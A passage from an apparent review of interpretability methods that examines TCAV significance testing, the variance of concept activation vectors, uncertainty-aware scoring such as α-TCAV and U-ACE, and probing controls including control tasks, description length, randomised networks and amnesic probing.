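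For comparison, the researchers showed 50 people saliency maps for two of the networks. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. People who saw them identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment supports the TCAV score more than it supports the significance test. It shows that scores can track a network's reliance on a concept, at least for two very different concepts in a few networks trained for the purpose. It doesn't measure how often the t-test passes a concept the network doesn't use, or rejects one it does. A network may also do worse on pictures without captions partly because its training set had none, so the ground truth is only approximate.

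### What a pass means

Passing the test means only that, for this network, layer, class and set of concept images, the average TCAV score over many draws of the reference set differs from the baseline by more than the variation between runs would explain. A pass means something different when the reference set consists of other concepts, as it does for the relative CAVs behind many of the results in Kim and colleagues' paper. If a relative CAV separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones, for example, a pass means that the zebra score responds to stripes as opposed to dots and meshes, which could happen even if the network made little use of any texture.

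A small effect can have a small p-value if there are enough runs. Suppose 500 runs average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then t is about 3.4 and the p-value is below 0.001, although the concept raises the class score for only 53% of images on average. With 30 runs, the same average would not be significant. Even a score of 1.0 may reflect tiny slopes. If "striped" passes the test with a p-value of 0.01 and "zigzagged" fails with 0.08, the analyst would still have to test the difference between their scores directly before claiming that "striped" matters more.

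Passing a significance test also doesn't confirm that a vector represents the concept it is named after. In the melanoma case, most accuracy cut-offs would exclude the clinical features when the reference images are random. Yet Nicolson and colleagues found that many of these features had TCAV scores that agreed across layers over repeated significance tests, and that scores for irregular features were high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. They still concluded that the vectors could not give meaningful scores. Someone who looked only at the significance tests would have reported that the model uses these features much as a dermatologist does.

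### What a fail means

A concept that the network uses can fail the test because of low power or because its vector is poor. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether the melanoma classifier was sensitive to features it should disregard, such as dark borders around the photograph or a ruler next to the lesion. At first, the scores for these features were often not significant. They then flipped the concept images at random so that, for instance, a dark border would not always be on the same side. The probes became more accurate, and the scores were significant at more layers. The classifier had not changed, so at least some of the earlier failures had come from the choice of concept images. Nicolson and colleagues accordingly described their non-significant results as little or no evidence that the model is sensitive to a concept.

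Even a TCAV score that is truly 0.5 doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant. If moving along the CAV strongly raises the class score for half the images and strongly lowers it for the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5 in every run. The concept then fails the test even though it affects every prediction.

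## The view that uncertainty should be reported instead of a cut-off

With a threshold of 0.05, a concept with a p-value of 0.049 is included in the explanation and one with 0.051 is left out, although the evidence for them is almost the same. On this view, the analyst should keep both and report beside each score how far off it could be. A t-test over repeated runs already measures the spread of the scores, but with a cut-off the reader sees only whether each concept passed.

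*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes a similar argument about explanations in general, on the grounds that high uncertainty about their validity can erode trust. Its example is LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to altered copies of the input. Random noise in those copies can change which features rank as most important, and users often overlook this.

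For CAVs, an accurate error bar depends on how much the vector varies from one draw of examples to the next and how much that variation changes the TCAV score.

### How quickly the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how a CAV varies when the analyst keeps the same concept examples and draws N new reference examples each time. The calculation is shortest for the difference of means. The concept average is the same in every draw, so all the variation comes from the reference average, and averaging N independent examples divides the variance of each coordinate by N. Adding up the coordinates gives

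variance of the CAV = (total variance of the reference activations) / N

Doubling the number of reference examples, N, therefore halves the variance. The typical error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting it to about a third takes ten times as many examples.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that as N grows and the concept set stays fixed,

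√N × (v_N − v_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance

where v_N is the vector from N reference examples and v_∞ is the vector that the procedure would reach with unlimited ones. This again makes the variance fall as 1/N. The proof assumes that v_∞ exists, that the reference activations surround the concept average on all sides, that extreme activations are rare, and that the constant b in the boundary shifts at a steady rate as the groups become more unequal. A similar result holds for the linear support vector machine. The sensitivity of any one input is a fixed gradient multiplied by the vector, so its variance falls as 1/N too.

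They tested ResNet-50 and other image classifiers, a small network that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000, two language models applied to film reviews, and two models that handle images and text together. For each N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 CAVs on fresh random draws and measured their variance, then repeated the procedure 10 times. They report that the variance fell approximately as 1/N throughout.

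The fitted curves are more complicated than that summary. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more reference examples do not remove. The table shows what the curves imply for one middle stage of ResNet-50. A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold fall.

| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
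| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

The three methods may produce vectors of different lengths, so only the last column allows a fair comparison. In that column, extra reference pictures seem to do little for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software. Wenkmann and Garreau expected some settings to converge slowly, because their theorem describes very large N. Whatever the cause, an analyst who assumes a 1/N law at N = 300 could report error bars that are much too narrow.

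The 1/N law also covers only the reference set. In their α-TCAV paper, Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as a random sample as well. For the difference of means, the covariance is then

Σ = (covariance of reference activations) / n_ref + (covariance of concept activations) / n_con

where n_ref and n_con are the numbers of examples. Suppose both groups vary equally and the analyst has 50 striped pictures and 50 random ones. Collecting a million more random pictures removes the first term and leaves the second, so the total variance falls by half and no further. Wenkmann and Garreau found in a separate test that more concept examples also stabilise the vector, although they warn that a large concept set can still represent the concept badly.

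### Why the score can stay unstable

The TCAV score can keep varying even as the vector becomes more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings, the score's variance stayed roughly constant as N grew, or fell at first and then levelled off.

They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. If an input's true sensitivity is exactly zero, half of all vectors give it a small positive value and half give it a small negative one. More reference examples make those values smaller, but the score uses only the sign, which is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose 10 of 50 zebra photographs are borderline. If their signs flip together, each flip changes the TCAV score by 0.2, and the score's standard deviation across runs is 0.1. If they flip independently, the standard deviation is about 0.03. Joint flips are common because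 all the inputs share one vector.

Few inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, but a small sensitivity has almost the same effect. If the true sensitivity is one hundredth of the noise from a single reference example, the computed sign is wrong 43% of the time with N = 300 reference examples. Reducing that error rate to below 5% would take about 27,000 reference examples.

Borderline inputs probably do not fully explain why the TCAV score's variance levels off as N grows. Part of the plateau may come from remaining variation in the concept vector itself. At one layer of a film-review classifier, the fitted curves give the score a standard deviation of 0.24 at N = 10 and 0.15 at N = 300 when the vectors come from logistic regression. With the difference of means, it falls from 0.21 to 0.04. The vector's own variance at that layer also levels off above zero under logistic regression, but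 falls almost to zero under the difference of means.

### From votes to probabilities

Schnoor and colleagues give each input a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how clearly its sensitivity differs from zero, instead of a 1 for a positive sensitivity and a 0 otherwise.

Take one input x. Over all the CAVs that the analyst could have drawn, its computed sensitivity S varies around an average μ with a standard deviation τ, the standard error. Schnoor and colleagues model this variation as normal. They also assume a flat prior, which means that every value of μ is equally plausible before the analyst sees any data. After the analyst observes S, the plausible values of μ follow a normal distribution with centre S and standard deviation τ. The probability that μ is positive is the share of this distribution above zero:

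calibrated vote = Φ(S / τ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the distribution below a given value. It is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive values.

The squared standard error of an input's sensitivity is τ² = gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance of the CAV and g is the input's gradient. When the CAV is a difference of means, the analyst can compute this without storing a matrix with 100,000 rows. The analyst takes the dot product of each example's activations with g, which gives one number per example, then divides the variance of these numbers in each group by the size of the group and adds the two results. Each input needs its own standard error because the spread of sensitivities across zebra photographs includes real differences between the photographs.

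In the toy case from the first section, zebra 4 had a sensitivity of 0.04 with reference set A. If its standard error is 0.10, the standardised sensitivity is 0.4. The hard vote is 1, but the calibrated vote is Φ(0.4), or about 0.66. With reference set B the sensitivity was −0.03, so the hard vote drops to 0 and the calibrated vote to 0.38. If all five zebras have a standard error of 0.10, the calibrated class scores are 0.74 with set A and 0.69 with set B, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 from hard votes.

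The flat prior affects the result. If the analyst expects most slopes to be small, and so uses a normal prior centred on zero with the same standard deviation as the measurement error, the calibrated vote for a standardised sensitivity of 0.4 is 0.61. The method also requires the covariance to be known, but in practice the analyst estimates it. An error of 10% in τ, which is typical with 50 examples, moves the vote only to between about 0.64 and 0.67.

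Schnoor and colleagues call the general method α-TCAV, after a parameter that sets how sharply the vote rises from 0 to 1. In standardised form, the vote is Φ(κS/τ). A κ of 1 gives the calibrated vote, a very large κ gives the hard vote, and a κ near zero gives 0.5 for every input.

κ can also be set to imitate the average over repeated runs. If the analyst splits the examples into s equal batches, each batch gives a vector with s times the variance, so it gives a positive vote with probability Φ(μ/(τ√s)). The smoothed vote from the full sample has the average Φ(κμ/(τ√(1 + κ²))). These are equal when κ = 1/√(s − 1), which is 1/2 for five runs. A standardised sensitivity of 0.4 then gives a vote of 0.58. Schnoor and colleagues proved that, under their model, this setting has the same average as the repeated runs and never a larger variance. The formula averages over the random division of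 a fixed pool of examples into batches, instead of sampling that randomness five times.

Smoothing reduces the plateau but does not remove it. The model gives these values for an input whose true sensitivity is zero:

| Vote for a neutral input | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard vote from one CAV | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated vote from one CAV (κ = 1) | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Average of hard votes from five runs | 0.050 | 0.22 |
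| Vote matched to five runs (κ = 1/2) | 0.032 | 0.18 |

None of these values falls as the sample grows, because the standard error shrinks at the same rate as the sensitivity. For a neutral input, the calibrated vote is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, as a p-value is when the null hypothesis is true. It varies more than the average over five runs, but it has the advantage of a definite meaning.

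### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and visible attributes. They kept the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 fixed, trained a new classification head, and repeated this with three model seeds. They chose ten attributes and ten species, and computed difference-of-means CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 examples. In each setting they redrew the examples 250 times and gave every method the same draws. For the repeated runs, they split the examples into five batches.

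Nobody knows the true sensitivities, so the researchers used the signs from a reference CAV, built on held-out examples, as the correct answers. They measured how well the votes matched these answers using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a vote and the correct answer of 0 or 1. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The reference CAV has two versions. The pooled version subtracts the average of all birds without the attribute from the average of all birds with it. If most birds with a hooked beak were gulls, this direction would partly represent gulls. The species-balanced version compares birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averages across species.

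The results mostly agreed with the theory. Class scores varied most with hard votes from a single CAV and least with the setting matched to five runs, whose scores also stayed close to the five-run average. The calibrated vote had the best overall Brier score against the pooled reference. Against the species-balanced reference, the more cautious matched setting generally did better, because the CAVs under test were pooled and pointed in a somewhat different direction. For some smoothed methods, the error in the class score against the balanced reference rose slightly as the sample grew, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

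Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The calibrated scores gave almost exactly the same ranking as the ordinary TCAV scores, and the matched scores almost exactly the same ranking as the repeated runs. The method helps an analyst judge how much confidence to place in a score, but it adds little for one who only wants to know which concepts rank highest.

### One vector or several runs

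The two research groups give opposite advice about how to use a limited supply of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of reference examples each to get a stable TCAV score. In one experiment, the variance of the average score kept falling as they divided 2,000 random pictures among more runs. Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing a single CAV from all the examples and reporting its standard error.

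Wenkmann and Garreau want to minimise the variance of a score made of hard votes. They reason that if the variance of one run's score hardly depends on N, averaging s independent runs divides that variance by s with little drawback. This holds for borderline inputs. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. They want the score to reflect all the evidence about the sign in the full sample.

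Under their normal model, the outcome depends on how strong the input's sensitivity is. The table gives this strength in standard errors of the full-sample CAV, for an analyst who splits all the examples evenly among the runs.

| True sensitivity | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard errors | 1 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| | 5 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| | 20 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
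| 2 standard errors | 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| | 5 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| | 20 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

For the weak sensitivity, splitting greatly reduces the variation and changes the average only moderately. For the stronger one, five runs are slightly less stable than a single run, and the average drops from 0.98 to 0.81. Twenty runs are more stable but hide most of a fairly clear effect. Low variance alone is a poor goal, because an analyst could reach it by making the batches so small that nearly every vote is a coin toss.

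The comparison is also imperfect because Schnoor and colleagues divide the concept examples among the batches too, so 50 striped pictures become five sets of 10. The usual procedure reuses all 50 in every run, so each vector is less noisy than the table assumes. But every run then shares whatever is peculiar about those 50 pictures, and averaging the runs cannot remove the error this causes.

The advice differs mainly because the scores differ. Both groups recommend a single large sample when the analyst needs the vector, for instance to steer a model. If the software offers only hard votes, several runs are safer for weak concepts and show the spread without assuming a normal distribution. If the analyst can compute standard errors, the matched setting gives the same average as the runs, but with less noise. The calibrated setting then gives a sharper answer for those who accept the flat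 prior. The normal model is doubtful with only 10 or 20 examples.

### Shrinking uncertain concepts instead of dropping them

An estimator can also use uncertainty directly when calculating a concept's importance. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposed one called U-ACE, which pulls the importance of a poorly measured concept towards zero. U-ACE gives every image a score for every concept, then approximates each class logit as a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are the explanation, and the method does not use TCAV scores.

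The concept scores come from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, so the user can define a concept with a phrase instead of a set of pictures. For each phrase, U-ACE looks for a direction in the explained network whose values follow CLIP's scores across the images. The quality of the best match is the cosine of an angle α (unrelated to the α in α-TCAV). With θ for the angle between an image and the phrase in CLIP, the concept score and its error are

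score = cos θ × cos α  and  error = sin θ × sin α

If the network represents the concept well, α and the error are both near zero; otherwise, the score shrinks and the error grows. Piratla and colleagues first tried to measure the error by repeating the fit on random samples, but found that this estimated the real uncertainty poorly.

U-ACE then fits the weights by Bayesian regression. Each weight has a prior centred on zero, and the prior is narrower for concepts with larger errors, so a noisy concept needs stronger evidence to receive a large weight. In a simplified case with many dimensions, the weight is approximately

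weight = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

where u is the concept's average vector, w is the direction that determines the output, σ² is the noise in the concept vector and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. If u · w, u · u and λ all equal 1, a concept with a noise of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with a noise of 4 gets 0.20. An accuracy cut-off would keep the first at full strength and perhaps delete the second.

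The researchers used 730 concepts to explain a scene classifier on 50 scene labels. They compared U-ACE with TCAV and with two methods that fit a linear model without tracking noise, one based on work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and the other on work by Oikarinen and colleagues. The researchers also fitted a reference explanation to human concept labels. The first two columns of the table give the average gap between a concept's rank under each method and its rank in the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

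| Method | Gap from standard, ADE20k images | Gap from standard, Pascal images | Shift between the two collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Based on Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Based on Oikarinen and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

U-ACE came closest to the human-labelled standard on both collections. The last column is harder to interpret because a smaller shift between the collections isn't necessarily more accurate. The standard itself shifted by 0.41, and an estimator that set every weight to zero wouldn't shift at all.

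Piratla and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find known incidental features, such as doors in pictures of doormats, among 2,020 candidate words. U-ACE placed the feature among its top 10 concepts for 25 of 40 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for the two linear methods. They did not systematically count how many of the other concepts in the top 10 were irrelevant. U-ACE also treats CLIP's scores as correct, which is risky in specialised fields where CLIP performs poorly.

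Shrinkage can hide the uncertainty that, on this view, an explanation should report. U-ACE gives near-zero importance to concepts that are rare or missing in the images, because their weights are uncertain. Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by the estimated weight divided by its standard deviation, so a concept that the network does not use and a concept that nobody could measure both end up at the bottom. The reader can tell them apart only if the explanation gives the weight and the standard deviation separately.

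### Can users do without a cut-off?

The strongest argument against a cut-off is that the analyst sets it before knowing how readers will use the explanation. An engineer looking for possible faults in a model wants to see even weak signs that it relies on a ruler next to a skin lesion, because checking takes only an hour. Someone about to accuse a company of building a racially biased classifier needs much stronger evidence. No single threshold suits both readers, and neither can recover a concept the analyst has deleted. A deleted concept also looks irrelevant, when a wide error bar would have shown that its importance was uncertain.

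Defenders of cut-offs can reply that people eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital should approve a model, and that nobody can weigh 170 concepts with 170 error bars. Readers who aren't given a rule will invent one, such as looking only at the ten highest scores or ignoring every concept whose interval includes 0.5. These private rules are worse than a published one because nobody else can check them.

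An analyst can report the uncertainty first and then choose a cut-off based on how bad each kind of error would be. If failing to detect that a model relies on the ruler is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of reliance is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed one, the accuser should wait until the probability is above 90%.

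Such a rule needs the probability that the claim in question is true, and α-TCAV provides only part of this. Its calibrated vote is the probability that the slope is positive for one input. Like a small p-value, a probability near 1 can come from a tiny slope and a large sample. The class score averages these votes, so a score of 0.5 could mean that the sign is uncertain for every zebra, or that clear positive and negative effects cancel out. A histogram of the votes would distinguish the two cases. The votes also share one vector, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, so an error bar that treats 50 zebras as independent would be too narrow.

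The probability also depends on choices the analyst holds fixed, including the model seed and the kind of reference picture. In an earlier paper on the distribution of CAVs, Schnoor and colleagues used a simple adversarial attack to show that a vector can depend strongly on the non-concept examples it is contrasted with. Before acting on a probability of 95%, a user would need to check whether it stays about the same with a different but equally reasonable reference set.

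## The view that decoding a concept proves little without controls and interventions

Accuracy cut-offs, significance tests and error bars all start from the vector that a probe returns. Critics of probing doubt that even an accurate probe reveals much about the network. A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the concept from the labels instead of finding it in the network. A network can also hold information that it never uses. On this view, researchers need a control to rule out that the probe learned the concept from the labels, and an intervention to show that the network uses the concept.

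The strongest evidence for this view comes from language models. Words recur thousands of times in a body of text, and linguists have labelled large collections by hand, so researchers can build controls that would be hard to build with pictures. A common test is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts from a model's activations for a word whether it is a noun, a verb or something else.

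### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task with no linguistic content. Their control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Cat" might be tagged as a preposition and "quickly" as a number. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up after its training. A probe can still score well on them, but only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

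A probe that reflects the model should therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control task. The difference is its selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

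| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large one-layer network scored slightly higher on the random rule (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%).

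Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the words, so a probe can more easily identify the word and guess its usual tag. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

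Linear probes did best in these tests, but that offers limited reassurance about CAVs, which also come from linear probes. The linear probe on ELMo had about 950,000 training words and 1,024 activations per word. A CAV may have 100 pictures and 100,000 activations per picture, so it can much more easily fit any difference between the two sets of pictures.

An analyst could build a control task for pictures too, by assigning random labels to something that recurs in the held-out set, such as the type of object. If the labels were shuffled picture by picture, control accuracy would stay near 50% whatever the probe had memorised, because no picture recurs in that set. The analyst could label all sofas and buses "concept" and all dogs and lamps "reference", then test the probe on new pictures of the same objects. If the probe scored 88% on "striped" and 80% on this arbitrary grouping, recognising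 objects might account for much of its success with stripes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for such a task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words.

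*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a more basic reason to doubt control tasks. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is a sound measure only if success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, but a model's activations also contain the identity of each word, which is most of what the control task requires.

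Selectivity compares how easily a probe learns two tasks from the same activations, but it doesn't neatly separate the probe's contribution from the model's. It also has no natural passing threshold. Hewitt and Liang offer it as a guide for designing and interpreting probes, and researchers still use it that way. For instance, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies a control task to part-of-speech tags.

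### Counting the bits

A probe that needs thousands of examples to reach 95% accuracy has found a weaker pattern than one that needs fifty. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this idea into a measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that predicts the labels, she needs to send only what the probe leaves uncertain:

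code length = − sum of log₂(probability that the probe gives to each correct label)

Sending a label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so she has to send that too, and a complicated probe that memorises random tags takes many bits to send.

Voita and Titov accounted for the probe's complexity in two ways. One adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, online coding, never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using a probe, and she and the receiver then train the same probe on that batch. She uses the probe to send the next batch, and they both retrain on everything sent so far.

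This example uses invented figures to show how online coding would work for two concepts with 160 labelled pictures each. By the last batch, both probes predict equally well.

| Batch | Bits per label, easy concept | Bits per label, hard concept |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 pictures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Next 40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Last 80 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 62 bits | 96 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 160 bits. The final accuracy hides the difference between the concepts, but the totals show it.

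Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo. At the input layer, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, a neural network with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code lengths, which here include the bits needed to encode the weights, gave a more sensible result, with shorter codes for the real tags than for the random ones.

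| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |

At the input layer, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten versions of the probe, while code length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten. This makes code length the more dependable measure, at least for large labelled collections. With only 60 pictures, a few confident mistakes at 6.6 bits each could largely determine the total.

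### What a network gives away before training

A researcher can also keep the labels and change the network. If a probe does as well on a copy with random weights, training can't explain its success. Alain and Bengio's results with an untrained digit network suggested this problem, which also appears in language models. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained layer, and a linear probe on the output reached a tagging accuracy of 96.3%, only 0.3 points below the result for ELMo's trained second layer.

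Description length separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. In a larger set of tagging data, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the input layer, but code lengths of 209 and 273 kilobits. The trained model had the shorter code on nearly all of their seven tasks. The exception was at the second layer, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where counting the probe's weights gave the trained model a slightly longer code (56.8 kilobits against 54.3). Online coding gave it a shorter one (55 against 65).

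*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper's test works like a permutation test, but it repeats the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network instead of on shuffled labels. The paper applies it, with 100 copies, to three probing tasks:

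| Task | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Input vectors already far better | Final layers significantly better |

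In the geography task, the random copies kept the trained input vectors but had random weights everywhere else. A linear probe on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing the vectors through random layers lowered this only to about 38%. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the whole model with geographic information that was mostly in its input vectors.

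The test guards well against unfounded claims about what a model has learned, but it is less suitable as a rule for excluding concepts from explanations. A random network still passes on much of its input, and according to the paper, a layer can fail the test and still contain information about parts of speech. Similarly, redness is present in an image's pixels, so a probe for "red" might do equally well on a trained network and a random one. The trained network could still rely on red to recognise fire engines, and an analyst who dropped the concept for failing the test would then remove a correct explanation.

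### Probes in large language models

Researchers now use linear probes on much larger models, often to monitor them for false statements or unsafe requests. The simplest control for these probes is a classifier that uses only the text, without the model's activations. If unsafe prompts in the collection tend to contain the word "kill", a classifier that counts words will find them as easily as a probe will. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with several text-only classifiers. Some count words, pairs of adjacent words or sequences of three to five characters, and one uses only the length of the prompt. The word and character classifiers are logistic regressions, like the probe, so the comparison isolates what the activations add.

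An equivalent control for CAVs would be a classifier trained on average colour or image size. If this classifier separated striped from random pictures as well as the probe did, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the network represents stripes.

Another check is to test a probe on data from a new source. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false medical statements in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. AUC fell by about 0.10 when the writing style changed and by about 0.03 when the medical specialty changed. When the probes were tested on other collections of medical questions, it fell by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other, and the format of the questions did not explain the loss. Mishra and colleagues conclude that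 the probes partly pick up the structure of a dataset, not only medical knowledge.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimated how well language learners wrote did not generalise to other collections of learners' texts. In one model, linear probes on the layers after the 25th seemed to detect nothing that generalised. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

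These failures show that the direction a probe finds can depend heavily on the examples, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found for pictures. They do not prove that a model lacks the concept. An analyst who drops a concept because its probe fails on new data may be excluding a concept that the model represents well, only because the vector was poor.

### Information that a task does not need

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed an experiment in which a model could not benefit from the property they probed for. The models were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied,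 it could not help a model choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense, where chance accuracy was 50%. For one type of model, the probe was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied. The corresponding accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for whether the object was.

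Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When the models in the main task started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. It was still above chance and still hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

In a final experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of letters instead of natural language. They trained a small network to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, while the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it, so spare capacity may be one reason why models keep information they don't need.

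These results show that a probe can accurately decode a property that doesn't matter for the task. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. The experiment also doesn't establish that the models trained on mixed tenses used tense at all, so it can't show how accurate a probe would be for a property that a model does use.

### Removing a property and measuring the loss

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns to predict words from their context. For a direction v of length 1, the deletion subtracts from the activations a everything that lies along v:

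a′ = a − (a · v) v

Removing directions once is seldom enough, because other directions may carry the same information. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how many words it still predicted correctly. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

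| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

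Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions, since removing it lowered their accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for removing random directions. The start of a phrase is almost as easy to decode, given that always guessing the most common label would score 59.3%, but removing it did not lower BERT's accuracy. A rule based on decoding accuracy would keep both properties in an explanation of BERT's predictions, but this experiment supports keeping only part of speech.

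The last row shows why the control is necessary. Removing grammatical relations nearly destroyed BERT's predictions, but it also removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging. Elazar and colleagues also tried giving the deleted property back to the model as an extra input. This fully restored accuracy for part of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

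The finding about phrases is also narrow, because it comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the words it had to predict and the deletion came after its last layer. When the researchers hid the words, deleting information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

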